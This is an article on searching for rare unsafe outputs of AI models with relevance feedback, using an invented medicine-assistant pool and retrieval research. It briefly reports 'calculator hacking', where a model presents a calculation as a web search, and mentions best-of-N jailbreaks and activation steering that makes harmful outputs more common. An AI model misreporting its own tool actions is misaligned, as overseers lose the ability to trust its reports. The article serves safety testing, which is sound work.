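# Iterative feedback-based search for rare unsafe behaviour in AI models

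## Rare failures and the idea of searching near those already found

Iterative feedback-based search is a method for finding unsafe outputs that an AI model rarely produces. A tester labels a few outputs as safe or unsafe, then labels the outputs most similar to the unsafe ones, and repeats. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1960s to find documents in a collection, and named it relevance feedback. It relies on the cluster hypothesis, the assumption that similar items tend to share the property the searcher is looking for.

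The models here are mostly language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt. A failure, or unsafe output, is an output that breaks the written safety criterion the tester has chosen for the search. The judge is the person or model that labels outputs safe or unsafe. The pool is the fixed collection of outputs, with their prompts, from which the tester picks items for review. The base rate is the share of outputs in the pool that are unsafe.

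### Why random testing misses rare failures

The obvious way to look for failures is to read a random sample of outputs. The share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the base rate, but when the base rate is low, the sample will often contain no failures.

In an invented example, a company has built an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and a tester has a pool of 200,000 of its answers. She counts an answer as unsafe if following it could physically harm someone. The pool contains 100 failures, a base rate of 0.05%, though she does not know this. Fifty of them (group A) give adult doses of a painkiller for small children. Another 30 (group B) wrongly say that two drugs are safe to take together. The remaining 20 are isolated failures. Each is unsafe in its own way, and its nearest neighbours, the answers most similar to it, are all safe.

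The tester has time to read 2,000 answers, which is 1% of the pool. If she picks them at random, she can expect to find one of the 100 failures. She has a 99% chance of missing any given failure, so the chance that she misses all 100 is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The chance that she misses all of group B is about 0.99³⁰, or 74%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, she would have to read about 5,900 answers. To expect to find half the failures, she would have to read half the pool.

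Real failures can be even rarer than the 50 per 100,000 in the invented pool. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They tracked, among other misbehaviours, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. It occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in the deployment of GPT-5.4, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain no case about half of the time.

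Williams and colleagues could measure such a low rate because another model did the grading. A cheap judge makes much rarer behaviours measurable, but *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's own summary of the work, says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a run of one million. OpenAI still relies on targeted methods for such cases, including red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

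Failures this rare matter because deployed models answer so many queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At the invented base rate, an assistant that receives a million queries a day would give 500 harmful answers.

### Measuring how alike two texts are

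A tester who has found one failure can use it to decide where to look next. If an answer gave an adult dose for a toddler, it makes sense to check other answers about children's doses before answers about sunscreen. Doing this across 200,000 answers requires a computer and a way to measure how similar two answers are.

The usual starting point is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A program computes these lists so that similar texts get similar lists. Real embeddings commonly have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an answer that recommends an adult painkiller dose for a toddler has the embedding (4, 3), an answer that recommends the same dose for a six-year-old has (3, 4), and an answer about storing eye drops has (4, −3).

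Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow from the origin and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (length of x × length of y)

All three arrows have length √(16 + 9) = 5. For the two dosing answers, the top line is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For the toddler's dose and the eye drops, the top line is 4×4 − 3×3 = 7, so the similarity is 7/25 = 0.28. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. An output's nearest neighbours are the outputs that score highest against it.

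The measure is much older than language models. In *Automatic Classification*, a chapter of his textbook on information retrieval, Van Rijsbergen (1979) credits the computer scientist Gerard Salton with treating documents as arrows in a space with one dimension for every index term. In the simplest version, a document has a 1 for each keyword it contains and a 0 for the rest, so two documents with ten keywords each and one in common have a cosine of 1/10. These keyword lists miss the similarity between "toddler" and "small child", which a modern embedding can detect.

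Neither kind of list measures safety. Two texts may be identical except for one digit, which makes a dose right in one and wrong in the other. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tests a related shortcut, which scores a response by how close its embedding is to the average embedding of known safe responses. Across four embedding models, this score predicted safety weakly or even in the wrong direction, and it did worse than simple features of style. Ranking improved when the score also compared responses with an explicit reference set, but an unlabelled set helped only to the extent that it contained unsafe responses. The experiments started from safe examples, but a tester who starts from unsafe ones has similar reason to keep her "safe" labels, since they help to show which differences matter.

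### The cluster hypothesis and relevance feedback

Relevance feedback came out of SMART, a research project on automatic text retrieval. In *The Smart Project in Automatic Document Retrieval*, Salton dates the project's start to 1961 at Harvard; much of the work moved to Cornell in 1965. The earliest experiments used a few hundred document abstracts. Salton recalls that it was obvious almost from the start that some exchange between the user and the system would help. He credits J. J. Rocchio and E. R. Ide with relevance feedback, and cites an August 1965 project report by Rocchio.

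Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, reason that people cannot write a good query for a collection they do not know, and so advise treating the first query as a trial run. The user marks which of the retrieved documents are relevant, and the program "moves" the query towards those and away from the others. In their two-term example, the query "retrieval of information" has weights of 0.7 for "retrieval" and 0.3 for "information". A document on retrieval systems, at (0.9, 0.1), has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the query, and one on information science, at (0.2, 0.8), has 0.61. If the user marks the information science document as relevant, the program takes the midpoint between it and the old query, (0.45, 0.55), as the new query. The information science document then scores 0.90 and the other 0.71, so unread documents like the one the user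 wanted will now come up first.

Algorithms differ in how far they move the query and how much weight they give to documents the user rejected. Salton and Buckley warn that a poorly conceived reformulation can easily retrieve worse results than the original query. They also note that by 1990 nobody had used the method on a large scale outside research, except in a few special-purpose systems.

Moving the query helps only if documents near a relevant one are more likely than the rest to be relevant too. Jardine and van Rijsbergen stated this assumption in 1971, and *The Cluster Hypothesis Revisited* (Voorhees, 1985) quotes their wording: "the associations between documents convey information about the relevance of documents to requests". An association here is a measured similarity. Van Rijsbergen's textbook has a plainer and slightly stronger version: "closely associated documents tend to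 be relevant to the same requests". It is stronger because it specifies that similar documents tend to share relevance, while the 1971 wording implies only that similarity has some bearing on relevance.

The hypothesis began as a claim about sorting documents into groups before a search. Salton favoured grouping because it saved computer time, though he believed it made retrieval somewhat less effective. Jardine and van Rijsbergen argued that it could make retrieval more effective, since a group containing one relevant document should contain others. Relevance feedback doesn't need groups in advance, but it also relies on relevant documents tending to resemble one another.

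The gain could be large in the invented pool. Suppose the tester has found one answer from group A, and that 10 of its 20 nearest neighbours are also unsafe. She would find 10 failures by reading those 20 answers, whereas she would have to read 20,000 random answers to expect as many at a base rate of 0.05%.

The figure of 10 in 20 is an assumption, and retrieval researchers devised tests for whether anything like it holds in a given collection. Voorhees reports that Ide's early work found that relevant documents are frequently more similar to non-relevant documents than to some of the other relevant ones, and concluded that one request may need several feedback queries. Groups A and B show the same problem. A correct answer about a child's dose is probably much closer to group A than any answer about drug interactions is, so a search that moves outwards from group A will reach safe dosing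 answers long before it reaches group B. Van Rijsbergen adds that even where the relevant documents do lie together, a search is not guaranteed to find them.

### From documents to model outputs

When applied to AI testing, the method searches for unsafe outputs instead of relevant documents, and a safety criterion replaces the request. The first query becomes the seed, an example or description of a failure that starts the search. The cluster hypothesis becomes the claim that similar outputs tend to break the same safety criterion.

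*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence for it. The paper samples many responses to the same safety-critical prompt and finds that the unsafe ones cluster in regions largely distinct from the refusals. But refusals are easy to distinguish because they tend to use stock phrases. An embedding can separate "I can't help with that" from a page of instructions without capturing anything about harm. A search through the medicine answers would have to separate bad instructions from good ones, which is harder.

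The translation from documents to prompts is also imperfect, because a document's text stays the same, whereas a language model picks its words partly by chance and can answer the same prompt safely today and unsafely tomorrow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful response. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. These figures depend heavily on an automated judge. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to about 63% of requests even if every response were safe. Still, a prompt is better described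 by its probability of producing the behaviour than by a safe or unsafe label. Jones and colleagues call this probability the elicitation probability. Because a pool with one answer per prompt records only one random response to each, some of the 20 isolated failures might have had unsafe neighbours if the tester had asked the same questions again.

Unlike a library, a model can always produce more outputs, so recall, the share of all failures that the search has found, makes sense only relative to a fixed pool. Results from the pool apply to the model in use only to the extent that the pool resembles that use. Williams and colleagues built their pool by having the new model answer real conversations from an earlier deployment, and from it they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. They attribute the gap mainly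 to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better searching within the pool cannot correct.

Unlike finding a document, which leaves the collection unchanged, finding a failure may lead a developer to retrain the model to remove it. The old pool then reflects a model that is no longer in use.

Relevant documents were rare in the four test collections that Voorhees used, but much less rare than failures in the invented pool. The average request had between 15 and 50 relevant documents, or between 0.26% and 3.4% of the collection, and even the lowest of these percentages is about five times the pool's base rate. The evidence that feedback worked on such collections therefore comes from searches in which a first relevant item was much easier to find.

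### The same methods under other names

Much AI safety work uses these methods without using retrieval terms. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) covers red-teaming a model when nobody has listed its possible failures in advance, which it compares to "searching for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". The red team samples a wide range of outputs and chooses labels that fit them, then obtains a classifier for harmful outputs and uses it to look for prompts that produce more of them. This is close to a single long round of relevance feedback, with the classifier in place of the query.

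Other researchers approach the problem through statistics. The survey of earlier work in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) discusses rare-event methods and behavioural tails alongside automated red-teaming, which aims to elicit failures. Angell and colleagues take the statistical approach, but part of their procedure resembles Rocchio's. They average the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) over a set of unsafe examples, then subtract the average over a set of safe ones. Rocchio's ideal query, as Salton and Buckley give it, is likewise the average of the relevant documents minus the average of the others. Angell and colleagues add their difference vector to the activations as the model writes, which makes harmful outputs more common, and then reweight the results to estimate the probability of such outputs from the unaltered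 model. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes its approach as "adaptive rare-event sampling in activation space". In adaptive sampling, earlier samples guide later ones. This approach also aims to estimate a probability, whereas the tester with the medicine assistant wants the answers themselves, so that she can read them and the company can correct them.

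## Defining an unsafe output, choosing a judge and finding the first examples

Before she can search, the person testing the medicine assistant has to decide what counts as one item, how to tell whether an item is unsafe, and where to start when she hasn't found any failures yet.

### The unit: prompt, response, pair or step

A researcher who labels prompts is looking for ones that tend to get harmful answers. Because answers vary between runs, she has to run each prompt several times and record how often the answer is harmful. This takes more computation, but it can expose a dangerous prompt whose one recorded answer happened to be harmless.

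Someone who labels responses without seeing the prompts can find failures that are visible in the text, such as an insult or a recipe for a poison. They will have trouble with answers that wrongly say two drugs are safe together. "Yes, you can take both" is right for some pairs of drugs and dangerous for others, and the response may not name the drugs.

Embedding the prompt and the response together keeps that information. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) did this with search queries and documents, and found that the same document could fall into different groups depending on the query. For the medicine assistant, the natural unit to embed is the prompt paired with its response.

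Harmful actions can be hard to find in transcripts from agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser. If only one of 200 steps is harmful, an embedding of the whole transcript will mostly reflect the other 199, and its nearest neighbours will probably be transcripts of similar tasks. Labelling single steps makes the harmful action easier to find, but whether a step is harmful often depends on context. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it, but a serious failure if the user said to leave it alone. Each labelled item therefore has to include the user's instructions and the steps just before it. Even then, a tester who looks only at steps will miss harm that builds up from many harmless-looking actions.

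The unit also changes the base rate. If each transcript has 200 steps and one transcript in 1,000 contains a single bad step, the base rate is 0.1% for transcripts but 0.0005% for steps. This problem arises in *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests programs that check citations. One outside count found 53 affected papers among 4,841 at a large AI conference, about 1.1%, but the programs check individual references, where the rate is well below that.

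### Writing the criterion

The tester's rule is that an answer is unsafe if following it could physically harm someone. This doesn't clearly cover an answer that gives the right dose of a drug but leaves out a warning for people with liver disease. She will find most such cases by reading answers, and then she has to extend the rule to cover them.

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* makes this reading a formal step. In the main experiment, the researchers wanted to find false statements by GPT-3. They embedded many of the model's statements, clustered the embeddings, and sampled evenly from the clusters to get a varied set. They had planned to label statements true or false by common knowledge, but after reading the set they added a third label, "neither", for opinions, vague claims and obscure facts.

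Two people then labelled each of 20,000 statements. They agreed on 60.5%. For another 27.7%, one person chose "neither" and the other chose true or false, and for 11.7%, one chose true and the other chose false. People often disagreed even though the criterion was drawn from the model's own outputs, so it would help the tester to have a second person label some of her answers before she relies on the rule.

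A criterion written for another purpose can give the wrong labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers counted a response as harmful if the model showed willingness to comply with a harmful request, even if its instructions wouldn't work in practice. This makes sense for a study of whether models refuse. But the medicine tester is looking for answers that are meant to help and would hurt someone, and a judge using the paper's criterion may label those as safe.

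### What judge errors do when failures are rare

Suppose she uses a language model as the judge, and it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers. It flags 90 of the 100 failures in the pool and about 200 of the 199,900 safe answers. Only 90 of its 290 flags are right, a precision of 31%, although it labels 99.9% of all answers correctly. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers instead, there are about 2,000 false alarms and precision drops to about 4%.

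In general,

precision = (base rate × share of failures caught) / (base rate × share of failures caught + (1 − base rate) × share of safe outputs flagged)

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, calculates how accurate a tool must be for half its flags to be right. At a base rate of 1%, it must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one. At the medicine pool's 0.05%, the same formula gives 1,999 times. To meet that requirement, a judge that catches 90% of failures could wrongly flag at most about one in 2,200 safe answers.

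Published checks of judges tend to use samples with many failures, so they show higher precision than the same judges would have on a pool like this. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take spoken input, humans checked 500 of the judge's labels. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, so 81% of its flags were right. With the same error rates on the medicine pool, it would flag 98 of the 100 failures and about 27,400 safe answers, so less than 0.4% of its flags would be right.

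Some judges agree closely with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a model judge and a human labelled 185 responses and agreed on which were unsafe with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.) A simple rule that searched for fixed phrases missed most of the unsafe responses. But 185 responses are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. Even if the tester checked 500 safe answers and the judge flagged none, she could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 0.6%. At that rate, the pool could still yield about 1,200 false alarms.

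The false-alarm rate also depends on which safe outputs are in the pool. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests programs designed to detect when an attacker has taken control of an agent. One detector scored an attack above a non-attack about 88% of the time. With attacks at 2% of cases, and a threshold chosen to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When all the safe cases were ordinary, 11.7% of its alerts were correct, but this fell to 3.9% when all of them were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. The medicine pool also has hard cases, since a correct answer about a child's dose looks a lot like an incorrect one.

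An imprecise judge can still be useful. If it flagged 1% of safe answers, the tester would have about 2,090 flagged answers, slightly more than the 2,000 she has time to read. If she read 2,000 of them, she could expect to find 86 failures, compared with one in a random sample of the same size. The judge's errors become a problem when she treats flags as confirmed failures, or lets them steer the search without reading the flagged answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 model judges in use at an education company, reports that a false-positive rate of even 1% overwhelmed the staff who reviewed the flags. The company came to pair its standard test set with severe cases that a judge should always flag. These cases guard against making the judge so lenient that it stops catching real failures.

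False alarms also inflate any count of failures. The tester's judge flags 0.145% of the pool, nearly three times the true base rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a standard correction:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

With the true error rates, this gives (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.05%, the correct failure rate. But if she estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.12% instead of 0.1%, she would conclude that the pool held 56 failures, not 100. She would have to check about 100,000 safe answers to tell those two rates apart, so the correction is unreliable for failures this rare.

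### When a judge's mistakes lie close together

The location of false alarms matters as well as their number, because the search moves from each flagged output to similar ones. If the 200 false alarms were scattered at random over the pool, most of their neighbours would be safe answers that the judge labels correctly, so the search would move on. But suppose 150 of them were correct answers that mention an overdose to warn against it. After flagging one, the judge would flag many of its neighbours too, and the search would treat them as a cluster of failures three times the size of group A.

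There is good evidence that model judges err in this way. All 43 false alarms in the *SARSteer* check followed one pattern, in which the model refused the request and then talked harmlessly about its topic. Mohtadi and Demartini used a much larger set of labels to compare four language models with human assessors on whether passages were relevant to search queries. Disagreement was concentrated in particular clusters, often around requests for definitions or questions about policy. It was greater in dense clusters than among isolated items, which is a problem for similarity searches because they mostly explore dense clusters. However, the study used relevance labels from older models, so it is only indirect evidence about safety judges.

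*Explore, Establish, Exploit* shows what can happen when such errors steer a search. As a comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on CREAK, an existing set of true and false claims, and rewarded a second model for writing prompts whose completions the classifier labelled false. The share of completions labelled false rose from 61% to 95%, but the completions showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were toxic or described violent events without making any claim that could be true or false. The search had found a kind of text that the classifier reliably mislabelled. Classifiers trained on labels from ChatGPT failed in a similar way.

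The classifiers trained on the human labels did better, and led to completions about American politics that resembled misinformation. They classified 74% of these completions as false, but this is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because the same classifiers had supplied the reward. On held-out data, they identified only 44% of the statements that people had labelled false. Their training data contained almost no political statements. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifiers had generalised, but the same pattern could have arisen if the search had favoured unfamiliar text on which the classifiers were unreliable.

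*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests the danger with more recent attacks on safety training. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but its counts and its description of the scores fit this reading.) One attack, best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after a correction for the judge's precision. Making so many attempts gave it many chances to produce a harmless response that the judge wrongly flagged as harmful.

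The title comes from the finding that four other judges, given a balanced set of these responses, were right only slightly more than half the time. This overstates how often judges are wrong in general, because one judge had already flagged every response, which removed the easy safe cases. But a feedback search also gives its judge selected outputs that resemble failures, so the result may reflect the tester's situation better than a test on ordinary outputs would.

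Asking several judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two responses and measured how often they made the same mistakes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was about 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate on one set of questions, but with a correlation of 0.56 they were worth only about 1.4, and they all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a set of safety comparisons they were also much less accurate, at 71%. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones made the errors less alike. On the safety comparisons that mixed panel had the best majority vote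 of those tested, though on the other set the three leading models did better alone.

Judges also miss some kinds of harm more than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that model judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. Advice about medicines is probably closer to the financial advice. When the judge starts flagging a new kind of answer, the tester can read a few examples before she lets those flags direct the search. If the first ten answers are all harmless warnings about overdoses, she can correct the judge's instructions and relabel the rest.

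### Finding a first failure

The search still needs a starting point. Finding a first failure by reading outputs at random would use her whole budget on average, but four other ways to start would use less of it.

The simplest way to find a first example is to write a description, such as "recommends an adult dose for a small child", and look at the answers closest to it. This takes almost no effort, but it requires guessing what the failure will be. Another option is to write a synthetic example, perhaps by taking a correct answer and changing the dose. A synthetic example will look more like the assistant's answers than a description does, and the cluster of correct dosing answers around it is a sensible place to look for incorrect ones.

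If she doesn't want to guess, she can sort the pool into clusters and read a few answers from each, as in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. Suppose she makes 200 clusters and reads 10 answers from each. If all 50 failures in group A are in a cluster of 500 answers, a tenth of that cluster is unsafe, and she has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with about 39% from a random sample of 2,000. If they are in a cluster of 4,000, her chance is only about 12%. Reading the same number from every cluster therefore works better than random sampling when the failures are in clusters smaller than the average, here 1,000 answers, and worse when they are in larger ones. Reading 2,000 answers would also use her whole budget, so in practice she would read fewer from each cluster.

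The last way is to look at where a weaker or earlier model fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) tests this on agents trained to control a simulated humanoid or drive a simulated car. The final agents failed so rarely that random testing could miss every failure. The researchers therefore used the failures of weaker agents from earlier in training to build a predictor of how likely an agent was to fail from a given starting condition. A starting condition is like a prompt in that the same one can lead to success on one run and failure on the next. They then ran the final agent from the starting conditions with the highest predicted risk.

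For the humanoid, this approach found a failure after a median of 33 runs, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For the car, the figures were 5 and 1,000. The researchers also considered replaying the starting conditions on which earlier agents had failed. This is simpler but can miss failures from other starting conditions, whereas a predictor can give a high score to a condition that no agent has tried.

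The medicine tester could do something similar by putting the same questions to last year's version of the assistant. If 1% of its answers are unsafe, 500 answers should contain about five failures, and she can check how the current version handles those questions and others like them. This method depends on the two versions failing in related ways. The company may have trained the new version to avoid the old one's mistakes, and the old version's answers would not reveal a failure that only the new version has.

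### How the seed shapes what comes later

However she finds the first failure, it affects the rest of the search. If it belongs to group A, each new label moves the search further towards children's doses. Eventually she finds only correct dosing answers and the search seems finished, though she may not have read any answers about drug interactions.

Lawyers have argued over a similar problem in document review for court cases, where critics say that a poorly chosen seed can bias the whole review. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) compared searches that each started from one document: a random relevant one, the best result of a keyword search, or a synthetic one made from the topic's description. Any consistent advantage of one kind of seed was small, and much smaller than the chance differences between runs.

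This is encouraging, but their topics were each about a single subject, such as consumer prices or fantasy football. A safety criterion can cover failures that have no subject in common, as groups A and B show. Cormack and Grossman's worst results came on topics where the search found hardly anything beyond its seed, and they suggest that a user who sees this should start again with another seed. That problem is easier to notice than a search that finds all 50 failures in group A and none in group B, because the user sees many failures found and may think the search has worked.

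The tester can reduce the risk by starting several searches from different kinds of seeds, say one for children's doses, one for drug interactions, one for advice in pregnancy, and a few failures of the older model. She should also record which seed led to each failure. If most failures come from one seed, she can replace the others. She can also set aside part of her budget for random answers, which do not depend on her guesses about where the failures are. At this base rate, though, 400 random answers have only about an 18% chance of containing a failure.

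## Measuring whether unsafe outputs lie close together

After finding a few failures, the tester can check whether other failures tend to lie near them before using most of her budget on a search that assumes they do. Since 1971, retrieval researchers have tested a similar assumption, that documents relevant to the same query lie close together.

### Comparing pairs of items

Jardine and van Rijsbergen devised the first test of the cluster hypothesis, for collections in which people have already marked the documents relevant to each request. As Voorhees describes it, the researcher measures the distance between each pair of documents relevant to the same request, and between each relevant document and each non-relevant one, then plots how often each distance occurs in the two sets of pairs. If the curve for relevant pairs lies at clearly shorter distances than the curve for mixed pairs, the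 hypothesis may hold for that collection.

Voorhees ran the test with cosine similarities on four collections: MED (biomedicine), CACM (computer science), CISI (documentation) and INSPEC (electrical engineering). The curves were well separated for all except CISI. But she doubted that the test was suitable, because mixed pairs far outnumber relevant pairs. Even if only a tiny fraction of mixed pairs are very similar, a relevant document may have many non-relevant documents close to it.

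In the medicine pool, the 100 failures form 4,950 pairs with each other and 19,990,000 pairs with safe answers. Suppose 20% of the failure-failure pairs and 0.1% of the failure-safe pairs have a similarity above 0.9. The curves would look well separated, since two failures would be 200 times as likely to be this similar as a failure and a safe answer. But if the tester read every answer this similar to a given failure, she would read about 200 safe answers and only about 20 unsafe ones.

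Two studies use looser versions of this comparison. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) finds that the average distance between a safe and an unsafe response is usually larger than the average distance between two responses with the same label. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* plots 1,024 responses to each of three prompts in two dimensions. Two of the plots have clear clusters, while in the third the safe and unsafe responses overlap more. Neither study counts the safe responses close to an unsafe one, which determines how much a tester has to read.

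### Voorhees's nearest-neighbour test

Voorhees proposed counting relevant neighbours directly. For every request with more than one relevant document, she took each relevant document, ranked all the others by their similarity to it, and counted how many of the first five were relevant to the same request. She says the choice of five was arbitrary. The columns headed 0 to 5 show the percentage of each collection's relevant documents with that many relevant neighbours. The last three columns are calculated from her figures.

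| Collection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average share of the five that are relevant | Relevant share of the whole collection | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MED | 8% | 11% | 17% | 23% | 24% | 17% | 59% | 2.2% | 26 |
| CACM | 28% | 29% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 3% | 30% | 0.48% | 62 |
| CISI | 38% | 30% | 20% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 22% | 3.4% | 7 |
| INSPEC | 46% | 24% | 14% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 23% | 0.26% | 88 |

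Voorhees concluded that the cluster hypothesis holds for MED but not for CISI, and to a limited extent for the other two collections. INSPEC had passed the older test, yet nearly half of its relevant documents had no relevant neighbour. She thinks its curves probably separated because of the 9% of relevant documents with four or five relevant neighbours. She suggests that most INSPEC requests were either general, with relevant documents scattered through the collection, or specific, with relevant documents bunched together. Looking at the whole row is useful because an average hides this kind of split.

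The last three columns complicate her verdict, because relevant documents are 13 times as common in CISI as in INSPEC. A CISI document would therefore have more relevant neighbours even if neighbours were picked at random. A relevant document's five nearest neighbours are about equally likely to be relevant in both collections, but this is 88 times the rate for a random document in INSPEC and only about 7 times in CISI. INSPEC has the most relevant documents without relevant neighbours, yet it is also where searching near a relevant document improves most on searching at random. *The effectiveness of query-based hierarchic clustering of documents for information retrieval* (Tombros, 2002) credits El-Hamdouchi and Willett with noticing that Voorhees's test implicitly assumes the same share of relevant documents in every collection.

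### Whether the tests predict a better search

Voorhees also checked whether her test predicted when clusters would improve a search. An ordinary search compares the query with every document. Her cluster search first found the clusters that best matched the query, then picked the best documents from them, which usually worked better than retrieving whole clusters. On MED, 60% of the first ten documents from the cluster search were relevant, against 58% for the ordinary search. On CISI, the figures were 27% and 25%. The cluster search did worse on CACM, with 19% against 25%, and on INSPEC, with 28% against 35%.

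The cluster search therefore had a small advantage on the collection that did best on her test and on one that failed it. Voorhees explains that the cluster search's success also depends on how similar the documents are to the query, which neither test measures. She adds that these two collections were the smaller ones. The similarity of relevant documents to one another did seem to affect how well searches worked overall, since every method did best on MED.

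This result is less discouraging for relevance feedback than for cluster search. A tester who starts by reading the five nearest neighbours of a known failure is doing what the test measures, so the test result should predict her first step well. It may predict later steps poorly, as the search moves away from the failures she tested.

*Techniques for the measurement of clustering tendency in document retrieval systems* (El-Hamdouchi and Willett, 1987) later applied three tests to seven collections and found that the tests did not fully agree, so the choice of test matters too. According to Tombros, a "density test" best predicted how well small clusters worked, followed by Voorhees's test and then the comparison of pairs. The density test divides the average number of terms in a document by the number of terms in the collection's vocabulary, so it does not depend on which documents are relevant.

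Raiber and Kurland (2014) report stronger disagreement between tests in *The correlation between cluster hypothesis tests and the effectiveness of cluster-based retrieval*. Some tests were often negatively correlated with one another, so a collection that scored well on one tended to score badly on another. In several settings, some tests were also negatively correlated with the benefit of using clusters. The results depended partly on how many top-ranked documents they analysed. A tester should therefore choose a test that resembles the search she plans to run, and should not rely much on a high score from a different one.

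### Groups that do not connect

Voorhees's test covers only a document's nearest neighbours. In *A New Measure of the Cluster Hypothesis*, Smucker and Allan (2009) compare two search topics that score similarly on it. On average, 55% of a relevant document's five nearest neighbours were also relevant for "mercy killing", and 58% for "osteoporosis". But getting from one relevant document to the rest was much easier for osteoporosis.

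To measure this, they take each relevant document and rank all the others by similarity to it. The rank of a second relevant document is its distance from the first, unless a route through other relevant documents is shorter. Suppose failure Y is the 2nd most similar output to failure X and failure Z is the 50th, but Z is the 3rd most similar to Y. The distance from X to Z is then 2 + 3 = 5 instead of 50. A person who read X's two nearest neighbours and then Y's three nearest would reach Z after reading at most five outputs.

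Smucker and Allan average the reciprocals of these distances and divide by the highest average possible:

score for X = average of 1/distance to each other failure / best possible average

From X the distances are 2 and 5, so the average of their reciprocals is (1/2 + 1/5)/2 = 0.35. The best possible distances for two other failures are 1 and 2, which give 0.75, so X scores 0.35/0.75 = 0.47. The final score is the average of these scores over all relevant documents. It was 0.44 for osteoporosis and 0.24 for mercy killing.

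Suppose that on the list for a group A answer in the medicine pool, the most similar group B answer ranks 5,000th. Its reciprocal distance is 0.0002, so group B adds almost nothing to group A's scores, however similar the answers within each group are. If the tester has known failures from both groups, a high result on Voorhees's test combined with a low result on this one is a sign that she needs a separate seed for each group.

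The global measure also reveals one way the local score can be inflated. Smucker and Allan tried 36 ways of measuring similarity on 150 topics, most of which gave some weight to the words of the query as well as to the documents. Two had the same local score of 0.53 but global scores of 0.32 and 0.22. When the query has too much weight, every document has nearly the same neighbours, namely the few documents that match the query best. Those may well be relevant, but they don't lead to the other relevant documents. The medicine tester could cause the same problem by adding her description of the failure to every answer before embedding it.

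### The neighbour rate of a pool

For model outputs, the average result of Voorhees's test is the neighbour rate, the average share of an unsafe output's nearest neighbours that are also unsafe:

neighbour rate = unsafe neighbours, counted over all failures / (number of failures × neighbours examined for each)

Suppose every failure in group A has three unsafe answers among its five nearest neighbours, every failure in group B has two, and the isolated failures have none. Then 50×3 + 30×2 + 20×0 = 210 of the 100×5 = 500 neighbours are unsafe, a neighbour rate of 42%. Dividing this by the base rate of 0.05% gives a ratio of 840. The isolated failures are a fifth of the total, which corresponds to the column headed 0 in Voorhees's table.

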